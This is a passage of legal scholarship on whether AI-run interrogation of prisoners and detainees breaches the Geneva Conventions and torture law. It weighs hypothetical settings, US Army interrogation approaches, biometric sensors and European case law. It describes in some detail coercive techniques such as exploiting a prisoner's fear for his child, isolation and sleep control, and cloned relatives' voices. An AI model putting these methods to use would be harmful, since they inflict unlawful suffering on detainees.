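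Some people held in a war between states qualify as neither prisoners of war nor protected civilians. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I sets minimum protections for them, banning torture, outrages on their dignity, and threats of either. In a civil war, common Article 3 bans torture, cruel treatment and humiliating or degrading treatment of detainees, and Additional Protocol II also protects them where it applies. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has noted that common Article 3 and the related prohibitions are customary law, so these bans also bind states outside the protocols. But none of these rules expressly bans all coercion in questioning.

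| Person questioned | Express ban on coercion to get information | Express ban on penalising silence | Other main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner of war | Yes (Article 17) | Yes (Article 17) | Humane treatment; no intimidation or insults |
| Protected civilian in a war between states | Yes (Article 31) | No | Humane treatment; no measures of intimidation |
| Anyone else held in a war between states | No | No | Article 75 of Protocol I |
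| Detainee in a civil war | No | No | Common Article 3, custom and sometimes Protocol II |

Siebert suggests that conduct amounting to coercion would usually be cruel or degrading anyway, so common Article 3 would prohibit it. This argument works for beatings and death threats but less well for mild pressure, because the drafters of Article 17 banned unpleasant treatment in addition to torture and coercion, presumably to cover treatment that falls short of both. A captured rebel whose guards take away his books until he talks has no such clause. His lawyer would have to show that losing the books was cruel or degrading, which it probably was not.

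A state can close the gap by policy. Siebert reports that Canada's forces give every detainee at least the protections of a prisoner of war. Al-Dawoody and Rodenhäuser explain that common Article 3 and customary law also bind armed groups. A rebel group that questioned captured soldiers with a commercial chatbot would therefore have to observe the same minimum as the government it was fighting.

### Whether pressure without a threat is coercion

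None of these treaties defines coercion. Setting C is hard to classify because the software uses the prisoner's fear for his daughter without threatening her, and he may well have had that fear before the conversation began. Whether this is coercion depends on what one thinks the ban is for.

Lawyers who would allow AI-conducted psychological interrogation can point out that interrogators have always flattered captured pilots, pretended to know everything already, or claimed that a prisoner's comrades had talked. Siebert treats ruses, deception and manipulation as lawful so long as they involve no inhumane tactics. She adopts a distinction between robbing a person of free will and merely causing him "to reevaluate a course of action". On this view, a prisoner who thinks of his daughter and decides that the war is not worth it has changed his mind for a reason of his own. The drafters also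 expected captors to keep trying to get information from prisoners. The committee that worked on Article 17 in 1949 recorded that it was "idle to harbor illusions" about this.

Zarrilli goes further and argues that coercion requires suffering. His article is about brain-reading technology, but the argument would apply to any painless method. He defines coercion as the use of force or threats that cause physical or mental discomfort, in order to make a prisoner reveal information. He bases the discomfort requirement on the English wording. He says that people "inflict" painful things, and that the phrase "any other form of coercion" makes torture one kind of coercion, so the other kinds must share its main feature, pain.

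The English wording is weaker support than it looks, because the convention's equally authentic French text has *exercée* ("exercised") where the English has "inflicted", and *aucune contrainte* ("no coercion") where the English has "any other form of coercion". Neither argument works with the French text. Article 31 of the Fourth Convention uses "exercised" even in English.

Zarrilli's historical evidence is better. In 1945 a British military court at Wuppertal tried German interrogators who had allegedly overheated prisoners' cells, denied them medical care and struck them. The court held that the prosecution had to prove "physical or mental ill-treatment". Government experts who met in 1947 to prepare the new convention wanted to make clear that it prohibited "maltreatment of any kind whatsoever". This history shows that maltreatment worried the drafters most, but not that they meant to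 permit everything milder. Their separate clause on unpleasant treatment suggests that they did not.

The ICRC takes a different view in its 2020 commentary, where the decisive question is whether a method "deprives or impairs the prisoner of the exercise of free will and autonomy". Zarrilli objects that this would make legality depend on the result. A soldier who withstood hooding and sleep deprivation would not have been coerced, because his will survived, whereas a painless brain scan would be illegal. But Zarrilli mostly ignores the word "impairs". A method can impair a prisoner's will, leaving him much less able to decide anything, even if he resists and never talks.

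But "impairs", read literally, could make the ICRC's test too broad, because a prisoner who has believed a lie has also lost some control over his decision. The test could then rule out the trickery that most military lawyers accept, and probably some flattery. A narrower test is needed to distinguish trickery from coercion.

Siebert reports one possible test, the argument that a captor has coerced cooperation if the detainee gives it to get relief from a situation such as the infliction of suffering. This explains the ordinary cases well, since a man who talks so that the guards will let him sleep is seeking relief, while the pilot who boasts to a flattering interrogator is not. In setting C, the prisoner may start talking about his unit to make the machine stop talking about his daughter, in which case the test would count his cooperation as coerced.

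A detainee's situation makes him more likely to hear a remark as a warning. Pejic, the former ICRC adviser, writes that a detainee's material needs and psychological well-being depend entirely on how the detaining authority treats him. A detained father cannot ring his daughter to check that she is safe, and he cannot leave the room. If his captor says "You must wonder who is looking after her", it can sound like a warning even if nobody intended one.

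Canadian courts have dealt with this kind of pressure in police cases. Siebert uses these cases for guidance but cautions that rules on confessions may be stricter than the wartime ban on coercion. In *Hobbins* (1982), the Supreme Court of Canada warned that an "atmosphere of oppression" can be coercive without any threat or promise. In *Horvath* (1979), a majority excluded a suspect's statements, and one judge found that a four-hour interview had caused the suspect's "complete emotional disintegration". In *Singh* (2007), however, the court accepted that police may keep questioning a suspect and trying to persuade him after he says he does not want to talk. Persistence or emotion alone is not enough to make questioning coercive, but a suspect can break down without being threatened.

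For a prisoner of war, the clause on refusal may be enough to decide the question, without any theory of free will. In setting C, the software brings up the prisoner's daughter when he stops cooperating. If this distresses him and the software does it because he refused to answer, he has been exposed to unpleasant treatment for refusing.

Because the clause also prohibits insults, which are only words, "treatment" can hardly exclude everything an interrogator says. A defender of the system could argue that it means conditions such as food and housing, not topics of conversation, since interrogation would have to end at the first refusal if asking another unwelcome question counted. That would be a serious objection to a rule against asking twice. But an interrogator who asks again about the artillery is still trying to get the answer, while the daughter has no bearing on where the guns are,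 and the software mentions her because doing so hurts the prisoner.

If the system mentioned her once, in an ordinary conversation about home, and then dropped the subject, that would look like persuasion rather than coercion. The verdict depends on how often the system brings her up, whether his silence prompts it to do so, and how he reacts. The captors' logs should contain all three.

### The US Army's approaches

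Treaty interpretation also takes account of what states do. Unlike most armies, the US Army publishes its interrogation methods, in Field Manual 2-22.3 (September 2006). The manual authorises 18 "approaches" for getting a detainee to talk and, with special restrictions, a nineteenth technique, separation. Several of the approaches depend on emotion, so the manual is evidence of whether a major military power thinks it lawful to exploit a prisoner's feelings.

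In the "emotional love" approach, the interrogator looks for an attachment, such as love of family, and focuses on the detainee's anxiety and his isolation from the people he loves. The interrogator then tries to show him what he could do to improve his situation or theirs. A trained American interrogator who learned about the detainee's daughter would probably consider this approach first. The United States therefore has a respectable argument that using her is not in itself coercion.

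"Fear up" comes closer to unlawful coercion. The interrogator identifies a fear the detainee already has, or creates one, and links relief from it to cooperation. The manual warns the interrogator not to threaten or coerce, and not to become what the detainee fears. It also lists examples of unlawful coercion, which Zarrilli quotes: threats to hand someone over for abuse, "implying harm to the individual or his property", implying that the detainee will lose legal protections if he does not cooperate, and threatening to separate parents from their children. An interrogator has very few ways to create a fear without implying harm. Using an existing fear is easier to defend, unless the captor already owes the detainee relief from it.

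That limit matters in setting C. Under the Third Convention, prisoners of war may send and receive letters, and if the captor has to limit what they send, it must normally allow at least two letters and four cards a month. The software could not lawfully offer the prisoner news of his daughter in exchange for his unit's position, because he is already entitled to his mail. Siebert notes that the manual has the same rule, allowing an interrogator to offer incentives but not to deny a detainee anything he is entitled to by law. She also quotes its definition of an incentive, which includes "the removal of a real or perceived negative stimulus". That phrase is too loose, because if the interrogator caused the negative stimulus, removing it in return for answers is coercion.

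In "pride and ego down", the interrogator attacks the detainee's self-image, perhaps his competence or courage, hoping that he will reveal something while defending himself. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 17, which prohibits insulting a prisoner of war who refuses to answer. In April 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the approach for use at Guantánamo Bay because his government held that the detainees there were not prisoners of war. In the memorandum approving it, he quoted the clause on insults and warned that other nations might consider the technique inconsistent with it. The current manual, issued in 2006, still contains the approach, with a warning that it can turn into humiliating and degrading treatment.

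Separation keeps a detainee away from other detainees for up to 30 days at first, and commanders may extend it. Where physical separation is not feasible, interrogators may use goggles or a blindfold and earmuffs for up to 12 hours. The manual guarantees only four hours of continuous sleep in every 24. It allows separation only for detainees whom the United States classes as unlawful combatants and, as Siebert points out, specifically forbids it for prisoners of war. So even the United States, which wrote this rule, does not claim that Article 17 allows an interrogator to isolate a prisoner of war to make him talk.

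One country's manual is limited evidence of what the Geneva Conventions mean, because state practice counts most when it shows that the parties agree, and nearly every state is a party. Lawyers also disagree about what the American manual shows. The ICRC supports its free-will test by citing the manual's earlier edition, which, like the later one, describes torture and coercion as revolving around "eliminating the source's free will". Zarrilli replies that this phrase describes the interrogator's aim and does not define the offence. The earlier edition did define coercion, as inducing someone to act against his will, but Zarrilli thinks this definition does not fit a technique that requires no act from the prisoner.

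US law now makes the manual binding. A 2005 statute limited military interrogators to it, and in January 2009 President Obama extended the limit to the CIA and other agencies by executive order. Section 1045 of the defence authorisation act signed in November 2015 made the wider limit permanent. No one held by the US government in an armed conflict may face an interrogation technique, or related treatment, that the manual does not authorise and list. The statute exempts the FBI and other federal law-enforcement agencies. It also requires periodic review of the manual and publication of any revision 30 days before it takes effect. Section 1045 was still in force in 2025, and a president cannot repeal it by executive order.

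The statute does not mention software. A human interrogator who used a program to suggest questions within a listed approach would probably comply. A program that conducted the interrogation by itself is harder to reconcile with the rules, since the manual was written for trained and certified human interrogators. The Pentagon could revise the manual, but it would have to publish the change first. A system that invented its own approach mid-conversation would clearly be hard to reconcile with the statute, because Congress limited interrogators to the listed approaches.

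Critics have attacked both the legality and the usefulness of the manual's methods. In 2014 the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors compliance with the Convention against Torture, called on the United States to abolish the sleep and sensory provisions of the separation technique. The Committee considered that limiting detainees to four hours of sleep a night for a renewable 30-day period amounted to authorising sleep deprivation and was unrelated to keeping them apart. *Educing Information*, a 2006 study for the US Intelligence Science Board, found that the approaches taught to American interrogators had almost no scientific research behind them and had largely been handed down from earlier wars. A developer who trained an automated interrogator on the manual would therefore be giving it methods that the United States considers lawful, but with little evidence that they produce the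 truth.

### Sensors on a silent prisoner

Article 17 protects a prisoner's choice not to answer questions, but an AI system may still be able to get information from him while he stays silent. For example, a system with one of the camera-based sensors described earlier could read out a list of villages and check for a change in his pulse.

Zwanenburg considers the related question of whether a captor may take fingerprints, iris scans or DNA from a prisoner of war who objects. He sets out two readings of Article 17. On the restrictive reading, a prisoner who withholds his name risks only his privileges, so taking his biometrics against his will adds a sanction that the article does not allow. The ICRC's 2020 commentary on Article 17 gives this reading some support, because it mentions biometrics only for prisoners who are unable to say who they are. On the permissive reading, a scan is another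 way to find out a name, not a punishment, and it need not be unpleasant if nobody restrains the prisoner or forces him into position. Registration also protects him from disappearing.

State practice favours reading the law to permit the collection of biometrics from detainees. US doctrine calls for collecting them rapidly, and Norway's manual on the law of armed conflict lets its forces take fingerprints, DNA, voice samples and iris scans to identify prisoners of war. Pejic counts Zwanenburg among those who accept collecting biometrics if it is done humanely and not as punishment.

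Only part of his argument applies to a system that reads reactions. A camera can measure a prisoner's pulse from across the room without anyone restraining him, so collecting the data may involve no coercion in the ordinary sense. But identification serves the prisoner's interests as well as the captor's, and the convention requires it, whereas no rule requires a captor to find out how a prisoner's pulse responds to the name of a village. The Norwegian manual's list includes voice samples for establishing identity, but that is no precedent for analysing a voice for fear.

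Zarrilli considers the stronger case of brain recording. An electrode cap can detect the P300, a spike in the brain's electrical activity that follows when someone recognises a meaningful item among irrelevant ones. The wearer does not have to speak and cannot control the response. In a laboratory study with a mock terrorist plot, researchers identified ten of the twelve "terrorists" and accused no innocent participant, without knowing the details of the plot in advance. Zarrilli concedes that this is coercion under the free-will test, because the machine obtains information the prisoner has decided to withhold, but it is lawful under his own test because it does not hurt.

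In 1961, the US Army's Judge Advocate General considered a similar shortcut, giving prisoners of war "truth serum". He concluded that it would violate Article 17, reasoning that the article protects a prisoner's duty to withhold military information. Zarrilli is probably right that this misreads the article, which protects prisoners and not their armies' secrets. The conclusion is still sound under the ICRC's test, because a drug that stops a prisoner from censoring himself impairs his will even if it feels pleasant. A camera does not alter his mind, so it is harder to fit under any definition of coercion that requires the captor to do something to him.

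Article 17 therefore leaves a narrow gap for passive sensors. If guards put an electrode cap only on prisoners who refuse to talk, they expose them to disadvantageous treatment for refusing. If they hold a prisoner's head still, they are using force to get information. A camera may escape Article 17 if it records every prisoner in the same way, whether he talks or not, and has no effect on how anyone treats him afterwards. But an army is unlikely to install such a system without using its readings. Once the software uses a quickened pulse to choose which painful subject to raise next, the reading becomes part of the pressure on the prisoner.

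The legal scholar Jonathan Marks has warned that such screening would lead to rougher interrogation of the prisoners it flags. Zarrilli replies that it could also clear prisoners who know nothing. That would require accurate sensors, and the studies described earlier suggest that frightened but truthful prisoners would often fail the screening.

Captors may have a duty to tell a prisoner about a sensor even when its use is lawful. Zwanenburg (2026), in *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, argues that transparency about biometric collection can be seen as part of the respect captors owe to a prisoner's person and honour, though military reasons may sometimes justify secrecy. Like Perez-Sales, he is wary of relying on a prisoner's consent, so a signed form agreeing to the camera would be of little use to a captor.

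### The rules applied to the four settings

Setting A complies with Article 17 on every reading, because the system asks open questions and the prisoner may decline to answer. The main risk is that the system can keep asking without tiring. If it repeats the same polite question for 14 hours, but only to prisoners who will not answer, the questioning itself becomes unpleasant treatment for refusing. Using the same fixed session lengths for all prisoners, whether or not they answer, would remove most of that risk.

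Setting B is also lawful as described. Rapport is an old and accepted form of persuasion, and the law does not require an interrogator's friendliness to be sincere. The setting could become unlawful if the guards isolated the prisoner so that the machine became his only company. He would then be talking to escape loneliness his captors had imposed, and they would be exploiting that loneliness if the system became cold whenever he held back.

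Setting C probably breaches Article 17. The better ground is the clause protecting prisoners who refuse to answer, because when the prisoner stays silent, the software raises a subject selected to distress him. Setting C probably also fails the ICRC's free-will test, although under Zarrilli's test a court would first have to find an implied threat and real mental suffering. The best precedent for the defence is the American "emotional love" approach. It would cover an appeal to the prisoner's feelings as a father, but it fits poorly with a rule that makes the software return to the subject of his daughter each time he stops cooperating.

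If the prisoner were an interned civilian, the clause on refusal would not apply, and the question would be whether this was "hidden" moral coercion under Article 31, which it probably was. If he were a captured rebel in a civil war, neither provision would apply. His lawyers would have to prove cruel, humiliating or degrading treatment, and the same transcript might not be enough.

Setting D is unlawful when the detainee is a prisoner of war. The guards isolate him and control his sleep on the advice of a system meant to make him talk. This is disadvantageous treatment for staying silent, and very likely coercion under any of the competing definitions. The captors could not defend the treatment on the ground that software recommended it.

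Using a synthetic voice to imitate a prisoner's relative is deception, which alone does not breach Article 17. If the voice told him that everyone at home was well and wanted him back soon, a military lawyer could call it a ruse, though a cruel one. If the voice cried, or begged him to tell the interrogators what they wanted to know, he would reasonably conclude that someone was hurting his family or was about to, which makes it a threat even though his family is in no danger.

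## When psychological pressure becomes torture or ill-treatment

Coercing a prisoner of war breaches Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention. Torture and inhuman treatment are "grave breaches", which the Convention obliges every party to prosecute, but coercion alone is not. The bans on torture and lesser ill-treatment also protect captured rebels and criminal suspects, whom Article 17 does not cover. Whether pressure amounts to torture or ill-treatment therefore determines how serious the violation is for a prisoner of war in setting C or D, and may determine whether there is a violation at all for a rebel.

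### The definition in the Convention against Torture

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* defines torture as any act that intentionally causes a person "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental", for a purpose such as obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion or discrimination. The definition applies only if a public official inflicts or instigates the suffering, or consents or acquiesces to it. It excludes suffering that comes only from lawful sanctions.

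The Convention does not specify how bad mental suffering must be to count as severe. Its drafters never discussed the question at length, as Cakal notes in *Debility, dependency and dread* (2018), a review of the literature on psychological torture. Nils Melzer, then the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, suggested some limits in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020). The suffering need not be comparable to the pain of organ failure, but discomfort that clearly could not make anyone talk is not enough. Between those limits, severity depends on the person as well as the act. Verbal abuse and the threat of a night in the cells may be enough to coerce a child, yet have no effect on a hardened offender. A vulnerability profile is therefore relevant, because a captor can use it to identify the acts that a particular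 prisoner will find hard to bear.

The intention requirement excludes accidents and, according to Melzer, pure negligence. An interrogator meets it if he acts deliberately and severe suffering is a foreseeable result, even if he doesn't want the prisoner to suffer severely. In his conclusions, Melzer also includes an interrogator who "should have known" that severe suffering would result, which is hard to reconcile with his exclusion of negligence. A criminal court would probably require actual knowledge. If software chose the words, whose knowledge counts is a question of responsibility.

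Purpose is rarely in doubt in an interrogation, since obtaining information is the first purpose the Convention lists. Official involvement is also easy to show when an army runs the system. If a contractor runs it, the army's consent or acquiescence is enough. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that courts can presume acquiescence where a state fails to investigate or punish torture.

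Humanitarian law does not always require an official's involvement for an act to count as torture, so a rebel commander can commit torture without acting for any state. According to the guide, the Geneva Conventions and the Statute of the International Criminal Court omit this requirement so that the ban also applies to armed groups. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reached the same conclusion in *Kunarac* (2001), a case about Bosnian Serb soldiers who enslaved and raped women in the town of Foča.

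The exception for lawful sanctions is narrow. Melzer argues that a sanction must be lawful under international as well as national law, which rules out indefinite solitary confinement or bans on family contact. He also rejects open-ended detention as a way to make a reluctant witness testify, though a fixed penalty for refusing may be lawful. In setting D, a captor could not justify isolating a prisoner as punishment if the isolation would end when the prisoner talked.

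### Ill-treatment short of torture

Article 16 of the Convention obliges states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that does not amount to torture, again where an official is involved. Article 7 of the 1966 Covenant and Article 3 of the European Convention ban both torture and ill-treatment but define neither. The Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, has declined to list forbidden acts or separate the categories sharply. Cakal reports that the Committee looks at the nature, purpose and severity of the treatment.

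International law bans both torture and lesser ill-treatment without exception, so a captor who stays just below the threshold of torture still breaks the law. The distinction mainly affects what happens afterwards. Under the Convention against Torture, states must make torture a crime and either extradite suspects found on their territory or submit their cases for prosecution, wherever the act took place. The Convention imposes no such duty for lesser ill-treatment. The distinction matters less in a war between states, where inhuman treatment of a prisoner is also a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions.

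Article 7 of the Covenant also prohibits medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. Melzer uses this clause to argue that a violation need not involve felt suffering. The clause could also affect how armies develop automated interrogators. Ordinary record-keeping is probably not a scientific experiment, but a developer who randomly assigned prisoners to two versions of the software to see which broke down resistance faster would be doing something very close to one. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention separately bans scientific experiments on prisoners of war unless their own medical treatment justifies them.

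### How the European Court has drawn the line

The leading case on interrogation without lasting physical injury arose from interrogations in Northern Ireland in 1971. Police selected 14 detainees for "interrogation in depth", using five techniques that British intelligence staff had taught them. They made the men stand spreadeagled against a wall, hooded them, held them in a room with a loud hissing noise, and deprived them of sleep and food. An official inquiry found that one man had stood at the wall for a total of 23 hours and another for 29. The operation produced a great deal of intelligence, including the identities of 700 members of both Irish Republican Army factions.

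The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the Court, unanimously found in 1976 that this was torture. The Court reprinted the Commission's reasoning in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018). The Commission accepted that most interrogation methods bring some pressure, but thought that a man deprived of the use of his senses could no longer decide with any independence whether to resist or give in.

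In 1978 the Court disagreed by 13 votes to 4, although Britain had not contested the finding of torture. It held that the techniques were inhuman because they caused intense suffering and acute psychiatric disturbances, and degrading because they aroused fear and feelings of inferiority that could humiliate the men and perhaps break their resistance. But it reserved the "special stigma" of torture for "very serious and cruel suffering", which it thought the techniques did not cause. Judge Evrigenis dissented, and Cakal quotes his objection that torture "no longer presupposes violence" and that people now develop it in laboratories that claim to be scientific.

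In 2014 Ireland asked the Court to revise the 1978 judgment, arguing that newly released British files showed that a psychiatrist who testified for Britain had misled the Commission about the techniques' lasting effects. The Court refused in 2018, by six votes to one. It doubted that the files proved this and noted that the 1978 judges had not relied on long-term effects. The Grand Chamber then declined to take the case (*Ireland's bid to reopen 'hooded men' torture case fails in Europe*, The Irish Times). Greene (2018), a law lecturer at Durham, criticised the Court for missing a chance to correct a wrong that had done damage around the world. Ireland had similarly told the Court that Israel in 1999 and the United States in 2002 had relied on the judgment to argue that certain conduct was not torture.

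The 2018 refusal is weak authority for a modern interrogator to rely on, because the judges had to apply the law as it stood in 1978. The Court had since said, in *Selmouni* (1999), that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had once called only inhuman. Judge O'Leary, dissenting in 2018, quoted two British judges who thought that the five techniques might well count as torture today, and they were very likely right. But *Selmouni* concerned a suspect whom French police had repeatedly beaten in custody, and the five techniques included wall-standing, which is physically painful, so neither case shows how the Court would treat suffering caused by conversation alone.

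*Gäfgen v. Germany*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2010, is a closer comparison. Police in Frankfurt believed a kidnapped boy was still alive and threatened the suspect with severe pain unless he revealed where the boy was. The suspect had already killed him. The threats lasted about ten minutes. The Court noted that they were premeditated and that the man was in custody and apparently handcuffed. It found that they amounted to inhuman treatment because they caused him considerable fear and mental suffering. The judges accepted that a threat of torture can itself be torture, but thought this one was not cruel enough to qualify. They also refused to weigh the boy's life against the ban on ill-treatment (Strasbourg Observers, 2020).

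In *Gäfgen*, the Court partly based its classification on the lack of lasting psychological effects. Oette, in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, considers this problematic. Lasting damage is good evidence that someone suffered severely, but it should not be required, because a resilient prisoner may suffer just as much at the time. *Gäfgen* establishes that ten minutes of explicit threats can be inhuman treatment. No court has decided how many weeks of remarks about a prisoner's daughter would also amount to inhuman treatment.

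### Melzer's account of psychological torture

Melzer defines psychological torture as methods designed to inflict severe mental suffering without using severe physical pain. He groups common methods by the basic need they attack: security, self-determination, dignity and identity, orientation in one's surroundings, emotional rapport, and trust in the community and its institutions. He says only that these methods may amount to torture or contribute to it.

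Several of his examples resemble settings C and D. Attacks on security include indirect threats against relatives and withholding or misrepresenting information about what has happened to them. Unpredictable schedules for meals and sleep take away a prisoner's control over his life. Interrogators attack a prisoner's need for rapport by winning his trust and then betraying it, or by confusing him with deceptive role play.

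Melzer, like earlier UN rapporteurs, also treats the victim's powerlessness as a requirement of torture, although Article 1 does not mention it. He argues that purpose, intention and powerlessness distinguish torture from other ill-treatment, not the intensity of the suffering. In 1978, the European Court said the distinction rested mainly on intensity.

Melzer's test is of limited use for comparing interrogations, because every prisoner is in his captor's power and every interrogator wants information. Both elements are present in setting A as much as in setting D. The comparison therefore depends mostly on intention and on severe suffering, which his definition still requires. But under his approach, a captor who deliberately causes a prisoner severe suffering to get answers cannot argue that it was bad enough to be inhuman but not bad enough to be torture.

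*The Méndez Principles*, an article Melzer co-wrote, argues that psychological methods have spread because they subjugate a prisoner without leaving obvious physical traces. Automated interrogation leaves no bruises either, but it leaves a complete transcript unless someone deletes it or never saves it.

A special rapporteur's report does not bind states or courts. Cakal found that other international bodies tend to set a high threshold for psychological torture and apply it inconsistently. Melzer's report is therefore a good guide to how the law could develop, but a prosecutor today would be safer relying on the European cases.

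### The narrower American definition

US criminal law covers less mental suffering than the Convention does. It requires "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four causes. The first is severe physical pain or the threat of it. The second is the use, or threatened use, of mind-altering drugs or other methods "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". The third is a threat of imminent death. The fourth is a threat that another person will imminently be subjected to death, severe physical pain, or such drugs or methods.

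Cakal reports two main criticisms of this definition: its list of causes is too narrow, and it requires prolonged harm, which the Convention does not. The UN Committee against Torture made the second criticism in 2006. Under the American definition, a prisoner who spent three days in terror and then recovered might not be a victim of torture, even if his interrogators had planned it.

*Personality Disruption as Mental Torture* (Luban and Newell, 2019) argues that the American definition nevertheless covers more than most lawyers have recognised. Luban and Newell say the clause on disrupting the personality was meant to ban methods the CIA had researched during the Cold War, out of concern that America's enemies were using them. These methods made prisoners physically weak, intensely fearful and helplessly dependent. They also argue that the debate over the CIA's programme after 2001 focused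 too much on about a dozen named techniques and neglected the conditions in which the agency held people between interrogation sessions.

Their argument applies better to setting D than to setting C. In D, the software influences when the prisoner sleeps and whom he sees, as well as what he hears during questioning. If the captors know that this regime works by making him dependent and disoriented, they could hardly deny that they had calculated its effect on his personality. In C, he may be miserable, but a few painful conversations a day would not normally disrupt his personality profoundly.

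Treatment that the US torture statute does not cover can still be unlawful. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 bans cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of people in US custody, though it defines such treatment by reference to the US Constitution.

### Perez-Sales's criteria for coercion through technology

Perez-Sales sees no fixed threshold between permissible pressure through technology and ill-treatment, or between ill-treatment and torture. He proposes that assessors weigh six criteria together, treating the first two as the core and the others as context or aggravating factors. Setting C shows how the criteria would work.

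| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Likely answer in setting C |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and persistence | Did the practice cause severe suffering, or lasting harm to identity, agency or relationships? | Depends on how long it lasts and how he reacts |
| Intention and purpose | Did someone cause or tolerate the suffering in order to coerce him? | The captors want answers and at least tolerate his distress |
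| Power asymmetry | Is he detained or otherwise in a weak position? | Yes |
| Opacity and deniability | Is the harm hard to notice, prove or attribute? | Partly, since no single message contains a threat |
| Permanence and redress | Can anyone reverse the harm, and can he challenge it? | He has little chance to challenge it in captivity |
| Collective or individual character | Does the practice affect a whole group? | Yes, if the captors use it throughout the camp |

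The core criteria largely follow Article 1 but add lasting harm as an alternative to suffering. The other four criteria were written for protests, borders and online harassment as well as prisons, and are less useful inside a camp. Power asymmetry is the same in all four settings. Using the software on every prisoner may prove that the captors had a policy, but it does not make any one prisoner suffer more.

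Opacity should count towards severity only when it adds to the prisoner's suffering. A prisoner may suffer more if he cannot tell what information the system has about him, or why it keeps mentioning his daughter. If his captors hide the logs from inspectors, abuse becomes harder to prove, but his sessions are no worse.

Perez-Sales acknowledges that clinical evidence on these harms is sparse and that individual accounts need corroboration. He calls for studies that compare groups and follow them over time. Until such studies exist, his criteria work better as a checklist for investigators than as a measure of how much someone has suffered.

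### Adding up small pressures

Perez-Sales, like Melzer, would judge an interrogation as a whole. Courts have done this for decades. In the Northern Ireland case, the Commission thought that sleep deprivation or a restricted diet might be permissible on its own, but it condemned the techniques in combination. The Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in *Krnojelac* (2002) that torture can result from several acts which, as Melzer quotes it, "taken individually and out of context, may seem harmless".

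This approach matters more for software than for most human interrogators. A reviewer who read the messages in setting C one at a time would probably approve nearly all of them. "Does your daughter know where you are?" is an ordinary question, but it becomes part of a method if the machine asks it forty times in a week, each time after a refusal to answer. A safety filter that checks each message separately would miss this pattern, though it would be easy to find in the full logs.

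Cumulative assessment can also go too far. Captivity itself is frightening, and Melzer would take account of outside stresses and personal weaknesses that the torturer does not control. If a court added up everything a prisoner endured, it could classify polite questioning of a very anxious man as ill-treatment. A sensible limit would be to ask what the captors added to the ordinary hardship of captivity, and what they knew about the prisoner at the time. In setting C, they added repeated references to the prisoner's daughter after the software had inferred that he feared for her.

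### Harm without suffering

Melzer and Perez-Sales would both extend the law to some harm that the victim does not experience as suffering. Melzer gives the example of interrogators who use drugs or hypnosis to suppress a victim's suffering, or his memory of it, while profoundly disrupting his mind. It would be perverse if they escaped a charge of torture because the drug hid the damage. He concludes that objectively inflicted mental harm can be enough, and mentions artificial intelligence among the technologies that might make such cases possible. The Inter-American Convention to Prevent and Punish Torture is a regional precedent. Its definition of torture includes methods meant to obliterate a victim's personality or diminish his capacities, "even if they do not cause physical pain or mental anguish". According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the treaty has 18 parties.

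Perez-Sales takes a broader view, in which the central question is often the cumulative damage to a person's agency, identity and relationships. He thinks that if torture means breaking the will, brain technology that coerces without causing pain might count as torture. But he says his focus on coercion is meant to organise the analysis, not to replace the legal elements of torture.

The broader view stretches the definition too far. Article 1 refers to "severe pain or suffering", and the states that ratified it did not agree to punish every serious loss of autonomy as torture. Criminal law should also give people fair warning of what it forbids. Loss of agency is an especially hard test to apply in a prison, because detention itself takes away most of a person's choices. If a prisoner reluctantly wears an electrode cap for twenty minutes and feels nothing, his captors may have coerced him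 and invaded his privacy. But calling this torture would put it in the same category as the electric shocks that Russian interrogators gave the captured Ukrainian sergeant.

Melzer's narrower extension is easier to defend, at least where there is evidence of serious mental damage such as psychosis or lasting cognitive impairment. Even then, a court bound by Article 1 would have to interpret "suffering" generously. Calling the conduct inhuman treatment would usually be safer, and Melzer thinks deliberately inflicted mental harm below the level of torture would almost always be ill-treatment. The broader list of harms is still useful as evidence, because a prisoner who stops writing home, cannot make simple decisions or no longer trusts other prisoners shows changes that help to establish how much he is suffering, even if he never says so.

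### Whether a machine makes the suffering worse

Legally, severity depends largely on the effect on the victim, so using a machine matters only if it changes that effect. No published experiment appears to have compared how severely detainees suffer under human and automated interrogation.

AI interrogation may cause more suffering than human interrogation because software can keep returning to a painful subject long after a human would have stopped, and can learn which subjects upset a prisoner most. Under the European cases, longer exposure makes a finding of ill-treatment more likely, and deliberate targeting is good evidence of premeditation.

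A prisoner may also feel there is nobody to plead with. Human interrogators sometimes relent when they see someone break down, and even a hostile one can be shamed or persuaded. Melzer offers the nearest support for this idea. He suggests that an absent or anonymous perpetrator can increase a victim's helplessness, much as a hood does, but he was writing about people threatened or harassed online. A prisoner might equally find an insult easier to endure from a machine that does not mean it.

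Other features of software could reduce suffering. It does not get angry, take revenge for a dead comrade or enjoy cruelty, and a well-designed system could apply the same time limits to every prisoner. In the health-interview experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, people who thought a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of disclosing things. Questioning by machine may therefore cause less shame, which matters because humiliation is central to degrading treatment. But software with a harmful rule will apply it to every prisoner, including those for whom a human interrogator would have made an exception.

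Replacing human interrogators with software could also leave a prisoner in solitary confinement. International standards define solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without "meaningful human contact", and according to Melzer, international law regards more than 15 consecutive days of it as torture or ill-treatment. A conversation with software is not human contact, however friendly it seems, so a prisoner could talk to it for ten hours a day and still be in solitary confinement. A captor who uses human officers could at least argue that their questioning is meaningful contact, although hostile questioning might not be. Perez-Sales similarly warns about "smart" prisons where screens replace contact with staff and visitors.

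### Severity in the four settings

Setting A is neither torture nor ill-treatment. Open questions from a machine that identifies itself cause too little suffering, even though the prisoner is powerless and his captors want information. This could change if sessions went on long enough to exhaust him, or if the machine replaced nearly all his human contact.

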